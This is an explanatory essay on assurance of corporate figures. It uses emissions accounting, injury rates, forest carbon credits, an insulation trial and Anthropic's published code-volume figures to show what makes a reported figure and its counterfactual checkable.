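IFAC found that 97% of audit firms' engagements in 2021 gave limited assurance, compared with 58% of other providers' engagements. The other 42% includes both reasonable assurance and "moderate" assurance, a term from AA1000AS that some non-accountants use. The pattern doesn't hold in the United States, where non-auditors issue about two-thirds of the reports and nearly all of those are limited.

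### What the law requires

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and Australia chose to start with limited assurance and planned to move to reasonable assurance later. The EU has since dropped its plan to make that move.

The EU's original sustainability reporting law allowed the European Commission to require reasonable assurance later, if it found this feasible. A directive published in February 2026, part of the Omnibus I simplification package, removed that option. ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, explains that the directive also restricted mandatory reporting to companies with more than 1,000 staff and over €450 million in revenue. Those companies still need limited assurance.

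The EU does not yet have a common standard for that work. The directive moved the deadline for one from October 2026 to July 2027, and The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a consultation on a draft in November. The EU cited companies' complaints about assurance providers' work as one consideration for the new standard, and acknowledged that the lack of common rules had contributed to the problems.

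California's SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions. Scope 1 emissions come from sources a company owns or controls, such as gas boilers, and Scope 2 emissions come from the energy it buys, such as electricity. The statute calls for limited assurance on both from 2026 and reasonable assurance from 2030, though the state's regulator told companies in late 2025 that it would not require assurance for the first reports.

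Those reports were due on 10 November 2026. The day before, a federal appeals court declined to block them, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains. But the court found that the law's requirements for Scope 3 emissions, those of suppliers, customers and others in the value chain, probably violated the First Amendment. Scope 3 reporting is on hold, and so is the limited assurance of those figures envisaged in the law from 2030.

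Australia has the most detailed plan. In January 2025, its Auditing and Assurance Standards Board published a timetable for assurance of the climate reports that large companies must now produce. In a company's first year of reporting, the auditor gives limited assurance on Scope 1 and 2 emissions and on some disclosures about governance and strategy. In the second and third years, limited assurance extends to the whole report, and from the fourth year the auditor must give reasonable assurance on all of it. The largest companies began with financial years starting in 2025, so those that report by calendar year will reach reasonable assurance in 2028.

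The IAASB wrote in January 2025 that most jurisdictions with mandatory assurance were starting at the limited level and planned to move to reasonable assurance over time. Without the EU, that plan looks much less like an international consensus.

### Whether to stop at limited assurance

The case for stopping at limited assurance is mostly about cost. When the Commission proposed dropping reasonable assurance in 2025, it argued that this would spare companies higher assurance fees. The fees themselves may not be the main problem. In a 2022 proposal for a climate disclosure rule, which it later scaled back, the SEC estimated that large listed companies would pay a median of about $110,000 a year for limited assurance on their Scope 1 and 2 emissions and about $175,000 for reasonable assurance. The difference of $65,000 is very little to a company of that size.

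The larger cost is probably internal, because the company needs records and controls good enough to withstand the testing. If shop managers text their meter readings to head office, the owner would have to build a proper system first. More testing also takes more time. Morrison reports that large American companies already publish their assured sustainability information an average of 124 days after the audit reports on their accounts, and reasonable assurance would presumably lengthen that delay.

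A company might also object that much of its total consists of estimates of other people's emissions. More testing of its own records would mainly improve confidence in the part that was already most reliable.

The accountants' federation IFAC (2023) called on regulators to commit to requiring reasonable assurance, which Kevin Dancey, its chief executive at the time, described as "a necessary final step". IFAC's members would earn the extra fees, and almost all the assurance they were selling at the time was limited.

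A better reply is based on what users need. The IAASB points out that investors are used to audited accounts and may expect the same confidence in sustainability information. A bank that cuts the interest rate on a loan because emissions fell is relying on the emissions figure much as it relies on the borrower's profits. If the provider checked only 10 returns out of 2,000, the bank has much less protection than it may think.

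Cost is a good reason to begin with limited assurance, because a company's first few years of records are likely to be its worst. It is a weaker reason to stay with limited assurance permanently, because much of the expense is for building better systems, which the company mostly pays for once, while users need a reliable figure every year.

ISSA 5000 also allows a combined engagement, with reasonable assurance on some figures and limited assurance on others, and the IAASB stresses that users must be able to tell which is which. The owner could buy reasonable assurance on the emissions total that determines the interest rate and limited assurance on staff training hours. An AI developer could divide its figures in the same way, perhaps with reasonable assurance on its use of computing power, which machines log automatically, and limited assurance on the amount of code its engineers merge.

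## Suitable criteria: what makes a figure checkable

An AI developer would have to define "merged code" in writing before it could get assurance on how much code its engineers merge. Under the international standards, a provider may accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable and readers can see them. Limited assurance involves less testing than reasonable assurance, but the IAASB explains that criteria unsuitable for one are equally unsuitable for the other.

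The provider considers the criteria before it accepts the job and again, more closely, once work has begun. How closely it examines them depends on who wrote them. If they come from a law, or from a recognized body that followed an open process, the provider may presume they are suitable unless something suggests otherwise. If the company wrote its own, the provider may ask why it needed to, how it developed them, and whether it considered what readers need, because a company may write criteria that make it look good, intentionally or not. AI developers mostly write their own criteria for measuring their research speed, so they should expect these questions.

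### The five tests

ISAE 3000 and ISSA 5000 use the same five tests of suitability: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability.

Criteria are relevant if the resulting figure helps its readers make decisions, so the same criteria can be relevant for one reader but not for another. Relevance also depends on how uncertain the figure is. In the IAASB's example, a retailer surveys some of its customers about its reputation. The result may be of little use to investors unless the criteria also require the retailer to disclose how it chose the sample and how many customers it surveyed.

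Criteria are complete if they leave out nothing that could change a reader's decision. Suppose the tile factory reports the share of its energy that is green. It needs to define "green energy" and "total energy", list the sites it includes, and explain how it measures both amounts. If it later adds its major suppliers' energy, the old criteria are incomplete because they don't define "major supplier".

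Reliable criteria lead different providers to reasonably similar answers in similar circumstances. The answers don't have to be exact. A company that estimates its market share from competitors' accounts will never get an exact figure, but its method can still be acceptable if the estimate is precise enough to be useful and the company discloses its assumptions.

Neutral criteria cover unfavorable results as well as favorable ones. A company that reports on a staff survey should include the questions with poor results, and the criteria may also need to control how it words the questions. Criteria are also not neutral if the company changes them from year to year to remove poor results.

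Finally, criteria are understandable if readers can pick out the main points and judge how much they matter. This can conflict with completeness, since forty pages of definitions may leave nothing out but be too hard for most readers to follow.

### The Greenhouse Gas Protocol

The best-known criteria for emissions are in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development first published in 2001. A company first sets a boundary by counting either its ownership share of each operation's emissions or all emissions from the operations it controls. It then collects fuel and electricity records and multiplies each quantity by a published emission factor, such as the tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted per cubic metre of gas burned.

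The Protocol does well on the five tests. Investors and regulators use the totals. A company has to include all the sources inside its boundary, or disclose and justify what it left out. Two providers given the same gas bills should get almost the same answer. A company can't subtract carbon offsets from its reported emissions, which removes an obvious way to make the total look better. It reports emissions in a single unit, divided into scopes.

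The Protocol also has rules for comparing years. A company picks a base year and has to recalculate that year's emissions if it buys or sells a significant business, changes its method or discovers a significant error. Without this rule, a manufacturer could sell its highest-emitting plant and report the drop as progress. Companies do not recalculate for ordinary growth, so a factory that makes more tiles will usually show higher emissions.

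The Protocol has a known gap for purchased electricity, because it allows two ways to count the emissions. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company contracted to buy, including through certificates from wind or solar farms.

The tile factory bought 38,000 megawatt-hours from the grid in 2025. If the grid emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour on average, the location-based total is 15,200 tonnes. If the owner also bought wind certificates for all 38,000 megawatt-hours, the market-based total is zero. The factory used the same electricity in both cases, and a provider could give a clean reasonable assurance opinion on either total.

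Real companies' totals can differ by even more. According to a 2024 Guardian analysis, Meta's market-based emissions from purchased electricity in 2022 were 273 tonnes, while the location-based figure for its data centres alone was more than 3.8 million tonnes.

Both methods have reasonable arguments behind them. A company can't choose which power stations supply its grid, so the market-based method gives it credit for the choice it does have, and its contracts may help to finance new wind farms. But buying a certificate from a wind farm that would have run anyway doesn't reduce emissions. The Protocol's *Scope 2 Guidance* (2015) requires companies to report both totals wherever such contracts are available. A draft revision, which went out for consultation in October 2025, would also require certificates used in the market-based method to match electricity use hour by hour and to come from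 a grid that could have delivered the power.

The IAASB accepts this sort of choice. A provider may still presume that recognized criteria are suitable when they offer options that give different measurements. But the reader needs to know which option the company took, so a press release that gave only the zero would be misleading, even though the zero is correct.

### Injury rates and the Texas City explosion

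A figure can also follow precise criteria and still be irrelevant to the decision someone bases on it. The most common measure of workplace safety in the United States, the total recordable incident rate, is a good example:

injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

The 200,000 is roughly the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. Federal rules define a recordable injury in detail. For example, a cut closed with stitches is recordable, but one closed with only adhesive strips is not, because the strips count as first aid.

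Suppose the tile factory's 250 employees worked 500,000 hours in 2025 and had three recordable injuries, for a rate of 1.2. One more injury would have raised the rate by a third, to 1.6. A provider could confirm the rate of 1.2 by checking the clinic's records and the payroll, but it's much harder to say whether a factory with a rate of 1.2 is safer than one with a rate of 1.6.

If injuries happen independently and the factory's underlying risk is constant, the number each year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. A factory that averages three injuries a year will have two or fewer in about 42% of years and four or more in about 35%. Three injuries in one year are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an underlying rate from about 0.25 to 3.5.

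Hallowell and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, found that between 96% and 98% of the variation in recordable injuries was random. The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) had predictive power only with more than about 100 months of data, and they found no discernible association between it and deaths. Companies nonetheless often quote the rate to two decimal places and use it to choose contractors and set bonuses. The rate does carry information over a long enough period or a large enough workforce, but one factory's figure for one year carries very little.

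The count itself is also often wrong, and usually too low. In the US Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), more than half of the occupational health practitioners surveyed reported pressure from company officials to play down injuries. More than a third reported pressure to provide less treatment than the worker needed, which can keep an injury off the record, as with the stitches. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, compared construction companies' injury logs with medical claims. Companies with a good safety climate left out 47% of the injuries they should have recorded, and companies with a poor one left out 81%. A company with a poor safety climate can therefore report a lower injury rate than one with a good climate. Assurance can help if the provider starts from the medical claims instead of the company's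 log.

Managers at BP's refinery in Texas City needed more than better injury counts to judge how safe it was. Injury rates had been falling, and managers had taken this as a sign that the refinery was getting safer. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid spilled out of a vent stack and ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

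BP commissioned a review from a panel chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker. The panel concluded in January 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported much the same conclusion that March. It also found that the recordable injury rate had been the only safety measure in the site's bonus plan in 2003 and 2004.

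Most recordable injuries are things like falls, cuts and strains. A refinery can prevent many of them with handrails and gloves while its pressure valves corrode. Explosions are so rare that the injury rate will usually look fine until one happens. The rate is therefore relevant to someone concerned about falls and cuts, but close to useless for judging whether the refinery might explode.

On the Board's recommendation, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard in 2010 with new criteria for counting process safety events, such as leaks above a set quantity of a hazardous substance. Companies still report injury rates, but they now have a separate figure for process safety.

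### How the figures for code fare

As a measure of research speed, the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic reported in June 2026 has a problem similar to that of the injury rate at Texas City.

The relevance of code volume depends on the reader. Someone estimating how many code reviewers Anthropic needs would find it very useful. Someone worried about the pace of AI development would want a measure closer to a threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, which refers to "dramatically accelerated" progress attributable to AI. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company told investors in November that it might reach this threshold imminently, based on internal estimates and its expectations of future models. The volume of code doesn't show how close the company is to that threshold.

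The IAASB similarly distinguishes a company's emissions, which an assurance provider can generally identify and check, from the company's effect on global temperature, which the provider may not be able to check because it is so hard to separate from the effects of deforestation and everyone else's emissions. In the same way, a provider can generally check what code an AI company merged, but may not be able to check how much that code changed the speed of research.

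The figure also fails on completeness and reliability, at least as published. Suppose an engineer replaces 900 lines of code with 1,000 new ones. That is 1,000 lines if you count additions alone, 1,900 if you count additions and deletions, and 100 if you count the net change. Without a written rule, two careful providers could disagree by a factor of 19. Anthropic presumably has a rule, since its software produces the count, but it did not publish one with the essay.

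On neutrality, Anthropic deserves some credit for printing its warning about overstatement next to the figure. It also wrote that it doesn't reward people for how many lines they write, so its engineers have less reason to pad the count than BP's managers had to keep injury counts down. But the company now uses a similar figure to sell shares. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus presents the later 45-fold figure as proof that Claude amplifies its employees' work.

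Some readers have already misunderstood the figure. The Brazilian technology site TecStudio turned 45 times as much code into 45 times the productivity in its headline, *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). Anthropic did not make this mistake, but understandability depends on what readers take from a figure, and the mistake is easy to make.

### Whether "merged" and "contributed" mean the same

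Anthropic described the eightfold figure in two ways in one essay, and the 45-fold figure in a third way in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October.

| | Essay, introduction | Essay, main text | Registration statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Code that engineers "ship" | Lines of code merged | Code contributed to the codebase |
| For whom | Engineers on average | The typical engineer | Average per engineer |
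| Rate | Per quarter | Per day | Per day |
| Recent period | "Today" | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Baseline | 2021–2025 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Increase | 8 times | 8 times | More than 45 times |

The essay's two baselines, 2024 and the 2021–2025 average, should give different multiples. Output per engineer was flat until it began to climb in 2025, so an average that includes 2025 must be higher than the 2024 level. If output per engineer in 2025 was double the 2024 level, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and an eightfold increase over 2024 would be a 6.7-fold increase over the average. If Anthropic weighted the average by its number of engineers, 2025 would probably count for more, because the company was growing, and the increase would be smaller still.

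The most likely explanation is loose wording. "2021–2025" may mean up to the start of 2025, or the rise during 2025 may have been small enough for both ratios to round to eight. This imprecision is acceptable in a blog post, but a provider would have to ask Anthropic which baseline it meant before starting work.

The more important question is whether the 45-fold figure continues the same series, and there is some evidence that it does. Code "contributed to the codebase" could easily be another name for merged code. The essay's chart of the increase is labeled "code contributed", which suggests that Anthropic was using the two terms interchangeably in June. Both figures are also daily amounts per engineer and use 2024 as the baseline.

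The registration statement does not define "contribution". Montoro points out that it could mean a line, a modification or a whole set of changes, and that Anthropic doesn't explain how much of the code reaches its products without human editing. The essay's chart also gives code per person, not per engineer, and the two figures could differ a lot at a company where people in other jobs now use Claude to write code.

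The two figures may also summarize engineers' output differently. "The typical engineer" suggests a median, while the later figure is an average. For example, ten engineers might all have written the same amount of code in 2024. If nine now write 8 times as much and the tenth, who runs a large fleet of agents, writes 378 times as much, the median increase is 8 times and the mean is 45 times. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the jump between the two figures came from a real increase over the summer and how much, if any, came from a change in how the figure was calculated.

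The share of code that Claude writes has the same problem. The June figure of more than 80% covered lines merged to production, the code that runs Anthropic's products and systems. Anthropic added in a footnote that its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. The registration statement's figure for September is more than 90% of code contributions. Claude's share has risen since May if this figure uses the narrower measure, but it may not have risen if the figure uses the broader one.

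The public documents therefore don't establish that "code merged" and "code contributions" are the same measure. The two measures probably overlap heavily, but a reader shouldn't treat the change from 8 to 45 as a trend. Under the IAASB's guidance, a company may refine its own criteria if it has a good reason and clearly discloses the change, and readers may expect it to restate earlier figures where possible. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing a one-sentence definition and a recalculated figure for the second quarter.

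According to Montoro, the company disclosed in its registration statement that several of its operating metrics come from internal systems and that no third party has verified them.

Vague definitions are common in the AI industry. In *From Claim to Check*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chaudhury audited 61 claims that 12 AI developers had made in 16 public documents, to see whether a reader could validate each one using only the information released with it. Only 21%, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the context of the evaluation.

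This was a small proof of concept that used the author's own scoring system, and it covered claims about models' performance, safety and reliability, not research speed. A claim that fails its test could still be true, and an assurance provider with access to internal records could check more than an outside reader can. But even a provider with every record in the company couldn't confirm an ambiguous claim, and developers could remove the ambiguity with very little effort.

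### What criteria for a speedup would have to fix

The IAASB allows a provider to check only part of what a company reports, so a developer could ask for assurance on its code count alone. The provider would then have to decide whether the engagement had a rational purpose. An engagement lacks one if it is likely to mislead readers or if its scope leaves out the topics that matter most to them. A clean report on a 45-fold increase might well do both if the developer used the figure to show how fast its research was going. To get assurance on a research speedup, the developer would need written rules on at least five points.

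A checkable figure for research speedup first needs a unit, the thing that research is supposed to produce more quickly. This could be completed experiments, improvements in a model's score on a fixed test, or the time a team takes to reach a goal set in advance. Each has faults. Experiments vary so much in size that a team could double its count by splitting each one in two, and a fixed test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Lines of code are easier to count than any of these, which is presumably why they are a popular measure, but they are further from what readers want to know.

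*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, and that developers should use several so that one can compensate for the weaknesses of another. Its proposals include staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, and the share of research spending that goes on capital. Using several metrics is a sensible way to understand automation, but assurance would then require several sets of criteria. A developer that published only the best result each quarter would fail the neutrality test.

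The boundary determines which people and which work the figure counts. The criteria would need to define a researcher or engineer by something more stable than a job title, and apply that definition to both output and headcount. If the total includes designers' code but the headcount excludes designers, output per engineer rises without any engineer doing more. The criteria would also need to specify whether to count experimental scripts, machine-generated files, and jobs that nobody would have done by hand, such as Claude's 800 fixes in April.

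The baseline needs exact dates, a stated type of average, and a recalculation rule like the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's. If a developer buys a start-up or changes its counting software, it should recalculate the baseline on the new basis. Even a well-defined baseline shows only what happened in that period, not what would have happened later without AI.

Quality is harder to write rules for. Anthropic reported in June that many of its staff believed Claude's code had been worse than human code in late 2025 and was now roughly as good, though not all of them agreed. That is useful evidence but not a criterion, because two providers couldn't apply it and get the same answer. A developer might count only code still in use six months later, or have engineers grade a random sample without knowing who wrote it. Counting surviving code would delay the figure by six months, and bad code sometimes survives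 because engineers are afraid to change it. Grading is slower and more expensive, but comes closer to measuring what people mean by quality.

The last point is how to treat added computing power and staff, since AI developers have been acquiring both very quickly. Suppose a laboratory completed 100 experiments in 2024 with 100 researchers and 1,000 units of computing power, and 600 experiments in 2026 with 200 researchers and 3,000 units.

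| Measure | 2024 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 100 | 600 | 6 times |
| Experiments per researcher | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Experiments per unit of computing power | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 times |

All three increases are correct, and without a rule the laboratory can advertise whichever it likes. Someone who wants to know how soon more capable models will arrive may care most about the sixfold increase, whatever caused it. Estimating what AI contributed requires at least allowing for the extra people and machines, and dividing by one of them at a time does this only crudely. The laboratory could follow the Protocol's approach to electricity and publish all three increases, along with the headcount and computing power used to calculate them. Chan and colleagues consider researcher headcount and the distribution of computing power relatively straightforward for companies to track.

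## Claims about what would have happened otherwise

A company that emitted 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide last year can support that figure with gas and electricity bills. If it also announces that it avoided 20,000 tonnes, it has no bills to support the claim, because the 20,000 is the difference between what it emitted and what it thinks it would have emitted otherwise. Avoided emissions are an effect, and any effect depends on a counterfactual, which people can estimate but never observe.

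A research speedup is also an effect:

speedup = time the work would have taken without AI / time it took with AI

Suppose an AI developer finishes a project in 7.5 months. It assumes the project would have taken 15 months without AI, so it claims a speedup of 2.0. If the project would really have taken 10 months, the speedup was only 1.33.

| Time without AI | Speedup | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
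| 15 months (the company's assumption) | 2.0 | 7.5 months |
| 10 months | 1.33 | 2.5 months |
| 7.5 months | 1.0 | None |
| 6 months | 0.8 | 1.5 months lost |

The project took 7.5 months in every row, so an assurance provider could check every timesheet, find no errors, and still not know which row is right. If the project would have taken 10 months without AI, the company has overstated the speedup by 50% and the time saved by a factor of three.

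The assurance provider can partly check the company's estimate that the project would have taken 15 months without AI. It can ask whether the company wrote the estimate down before the project started, and compare it with similar projects from before the company used AI. If those took nine to eleven months, the company would need to explain the difference. But these checks show only whether 15 months is a reasonable guess. A company's estimate of a shop's heating emissions may eventually be checked against the landlord's bill, but no record can confirm the 15 months, because the project was never done without AI.

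### How forest carbon credits work

The closest precedent for assuring this kind of claim is the market for forest carbon credits. Under REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation), a project protects an area of tropical forest and sells one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it claims to have kept out of the atmosphere. Companies buy the credits to offset their own emissions. According to the University of Cambridge, voluntary REDD+ projects generated over 150 million credits in 2021, worth $1.3 billion.

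Verra, a nongovernmental organization, runs the largest registry of these projects and writes the rules for them. Under its original rules, a project's developer chose a reference area it considered similar to the project's forest, measured how quickly that area had lost trees, and used a model to forecast how quickly the project's forest would lose trees without protection. In carbon markets, this forecast is called the baseline, although it is a counterfactual estimate, not a record of an earlier period. The developer then measured the actual losses, subtracted them from the forecast, and converted the difference into tonnes of avoided emissions.

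For example, a developer might forecast that a forest would lose 1,000 hectares without its project, record a loss of 100, and sell credits for 900. If the forest would actually have lost only 200 hectares, the project saved 100 and the developer sold nine times as many credits as it should have, even if it measured the 100 lost hectares perfectly.

Outside verifiers checked both halves of this calculation. *Science vs West*, an industry article from Ecosystem Marketplace, points out in the system's defence that an independent auditor reviewed the reference area the developer proposed. A third party also audited the results before the developer received any credits.

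### Testing the baselines

In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) tested developers' forecasts against what later happened in comparable forests. For each project, they looked elsewhere in the same country for areas with similar terrain, tree cover and pressure from deforestation. They combined a few of these areas into a "synthetic control", weighted so that its history of deforestation matched the project's. Then they compared deforestation in the two after the project began.

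Unlike a forecast, a synthetic control uses actual deforestation data from the same years as the project. If the government cracks down on illegal clearing, deforestation should fall in the synthetic control too, and the project gets no credit for the crackdown. West and colleagues describe the problem with forecasts in Brazil, where new policies greatly reduced deforestation between 2004 and 2012. Projects there had based their forecasts on the high rates from before 2004, so they probably took credit for some of the reduction those policies caused.

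*Science* published the final version of the study in August 2023. The study covered 26 project sites in six countries. Eight showed some evidence of less deforestation than their synthetic controls. For the 18 projects with enough public data, developers had forecast up to 89 million credits by 2020. The researchers estimated that 5.4 million of these, or 6%, represented additional emissions reductions.

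They suggest three explanations for the inflated forecasts. Developers may have extrapolated from alarming past trends in good faith. The rules also tended to fix a baseline for ten years, which discouraged updates when conditions changed. And some developers may have inflated their baselines to sell more credits.

### The replies from Verra and other scientists

Verra rejected the findings in *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), objecting that the study covered only 24 of Verra's 93 registered REDD projects and that many comparison sites were hundreds of kilometres from the projects, sometimes in a different type of forest. It also argued that because counterfactuals can't be observed, the researchers had no basis for treating their synthetic controls as better than the developers' baselines. Graham and Philipson (2023), who work for the forest carbon company Permian Global,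 made a similar point in a letter to *Science*.

The last argument is correct but leaves out a consequence that is awkward for Verra. If nobody can tell which counterfactual is right, buyers had no good reason to trust the one used to calculate their credits.

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) published a more detailed rebuttal, *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. One of them sits on an advisory group for Verra's standard. They found that some comparisons were poor. One project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protected dense rainforest inside a logging concession, but three of its four comparison sites were mostly savanna and none was in a logging concession. By their count, 24 of 30 project areas failed at least one of two standard tests for synthetic controls. When they removed one step from the procedure for choosing comparison sites, the result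 reversed for seven project areas.

They also objected to the satellite data, which miss some deforestation and report some that never happened. If these errors are equally common in both forests, then:

apparent saving = true saving × (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In one study of drier African forests, the satellite data detected 19% of deforestation and wrongly flagged 8% of stable forest as deforested. At those rates, a project that saved 1,000 hectares would appear to have saved only 110. For wet tropical forests, the data's creators report rates of 83% and 0.2%, so the same project would appear to have saved 828 hectares.

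Finally, Mitchard and colleagues found two errors in the calculations. One was that the study compared its estimates with the 89 million credits developers had forecast instead of the about 65 million they had issued. Correcting both errors raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%, which Mitchard and colleagues concede is "still far from 100%".

These criticisms are good reasons to distrust the estimate for any single project and to doubt that the overall share is exactly 6%, but they give little support to the developers' baselines. Robert Nasi of the research organization CIFOR-ICRAF, who took no part in the study or in Verra's review, told Mongabay (2023) that perfect predictions of this sort don't exist, but that the study had shown the existing methods to be "even less correct".

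### What later studies found

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects that had issued almost a billion credits. It estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions. The share for avoided deforestation projects was about 25%.

The share of claimed reductions that other kinds of project achieved depended partly on how obvious the counterfactual was. Projects that destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants, achieved 68%. A factory normally has no commercial reason to destroy this gas, so it is fairly safe to assume that the factory would have released it without the credits. The researchers found no significant reductions from wind farms in China that earned credits, because these farms seem to have been about as profitable as ones that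 companies built without credits.

Companies can manipulate even an obvious counterfactual. Some factories in Russia abruptly produced more waste gas once they could earn more credits by destroying it.

Two research teams separately assessed 26 of the same forest projects. One estimated that 10.5% of the credits were real and the other 18.5%, and their estimates for individual projects were only moderately correlated. The teams agreed that developers had greatly overclaimed, but often disagreed about which developers had overclaimed most. This disagreement would be a problem for an assurance provider, which has to reach a conclusion about one company at a time.

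Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, combined six evaluations of 44 forest projects. Their results are more favorable to the projects than those of West and colleagues, but no more favorable to the credits. West co-authored both this review and the one by Probst and colleagues, so they are not entirely independent of his earlier work. Thirty-six of the projects appear to have reduced deforestation, although for most of them the reduction was too small or uncertain to be statistically significant. Overall, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4 to 26.5. A few very large projects account for much of this excess, and the ratio falls to about 4 without the nine that issued the most credits.

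Swinfield and colleagues also tested the complaint that satellite data miss deforestation. In 36 project areas, a European satellite dataset showed a median forest loss of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% on the developers' own maps. Such omissions therefore can't explain the gap in general. West and colleagues used a different dataset, however, so this result doesn't show that theirs was accurate.

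Another common objection was that outside researchers miss local threats to a forest, such as a dispute over who owns the land. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) calculated how influential these missing factors would have to be to explain the over-crediting. The most influential measured factor was travel time to the nearest town. If a missing factor were just as influential, 13 of the 23 projects tested would still have claimed too much. If it were three times as influential, six still would have. Verra had called an earlier study by the same lead author "moderately reliable", a much more favorable verdict than it gave West.

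### Why the verifiers approved the baselines

Developers could choose their reference areas, and the areas they chose were at greater risk of deforestation than the forests they were protecting. Swinfield and colleagues give the example of a project in Peru where the forest was an average of 25.5 hours' travel from the nearest health facility, their proxy for accessibility. The adjacent reference area was only 13.8 hours away. It was also 78% forested at the start, compared with 95% for the project. Loggers and farmers could reach the reference area more easily, so its history was a poor guide to what would have happened in the project's forest without the project.

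Developers could also choose among several approved forecasting methods, and they tended to choose ones that produced more credits. For most projects, another approved method, or the same one with different settings, would have given a more believable forecast.

A verifier who checked whether the developer had followed the rules could therefore approve an inflated baseline without making a mistake. The fault was in the rules, which failed the IAASB's reliability test for criteria because two competent people could follow them and get very different answers. The rules also let the developer choose between those answers, and the developer earned more from a higher baseline.

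Assurance providers may normally presume that criteria from a recognized body are suitable, which is worrying for claims about research speedups. If an industry body published a method for calculating speedups that let each developer pick its own comparison project, a provider could confirm that a developer had followed the method, but readers would learn little about the actual speedup.

### Taking the baseline away from developers

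According to the Third World Network, Verra published new rules on 27 November 2023 under which it manages baseline setting itself. Independent data providers, who have no financial stake in the number of credits, now calculate average deforestation across a whole jurisdiction, such as a state or province, over a reference period of five or six years. Developers no longer choose the reference area. The ratings firm Calyx Global explains that Verra also shortened the life of a baseline from ten years to six because the past is a good guide to the future only for a limited time.

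Swinfield and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement but not enough, because the baseline is still a forecast. In jurisdictions without projects, actual deforestation has differed from this kind of forecast by as much as 100%. Those errors would cancel out if jurisdictions joined at random, but a government has more reason to join when it expects deforestation to fall anyway. The researchers would rather see credits issued only after each project is compared with similar unprotected forests over the same period.

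Comparing a project with similar forests would be more convincing, but West and colleagues acknowledge that a good match may not exist, and that people could deliberately degrade a comparison site to make a project look better. An AI developer would have even more trouble finding a match, because it would need a laboratory with similar staff, ideas and computing power that had decided not to use AI.

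### Home insulation in Michigan

Researchers can create a comparison group instead of searching for a match by choosing at random who gets the treatment. A trial in Michigan did this for home insulation, and it is a useful test of engineers' forecasts because its records seem to contain no serious errors.

The Weatherization Assistance Program pays for insulation, new furnaces and similar improvements in the homes of low-income Americans. Before work begins, an auditor inspects the house and enters its details into a computer model, which predicts how much energy each improvement would save. The program pays only for improvements that the model predicts will save more than they cost. Afterward, the contractor files a report on what it installed.

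Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, couldn't refuse the program to eligible families, so they randomized encouragement. They picked a quarter of about 30,000 households at random and helped them apply. Participation rose from less than 1% to about 6%.

They then compared everyone in the encouraged group with everyone in the other group, including families who never applied, to avoid comparing keen applicants with people who had no interest. In a simplified version of the calculation, if the encouraged group used 1% less energy on average, and encouragement had brought an extra 5% of its households into the program, those households must have cut their energy use by an average of 1% / 5%, or 20%.

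The estimated saving was also about 20%, which is respectable but much less than the model predicted. The predicted saving for these households was 56 million British thermal units a year (about 16 megawatt-hours), but the researchers measured 17 million (about 5 megawatt-hours). The improvements cost about twice what the saved energy was worth.

The shortfall is more likely to have come from errors in the model than from people turning up the heating in insulated homes, which is a popular explanation for shortfalls like this. The researchers sent surveyors to measure indoor temperatures and found that insulated homes were about 0.65 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, a difference that could easily have been chance.

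An assurance provider could have checked the inspection, the calculation and the contractor's report and found no errors, even though the predicted saving was more than three times too high. Regulators still rely on such predictions. Fowlie and colleagues cite a survey in which regulators in 81% of American states with significant efficiency programs measured savings using engineering estimates made in advance.

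The trial also shows how expensive a good counterfactual can be. Persuading people to accept free home improvements took almost 7,000 home visits and 32,000 phone calls, and cost over $1,000 for each additional household that took part. The trial's result applies most directly to households that needed this persuasion. The researchers also used a cheaper method, comparing households that had received the work with other applicants who hadn't, and estimated savings of only 8% to 10%. They suspect that errors in the program's records explain part of the difference between the two estimates.

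### METR's trials with software developers

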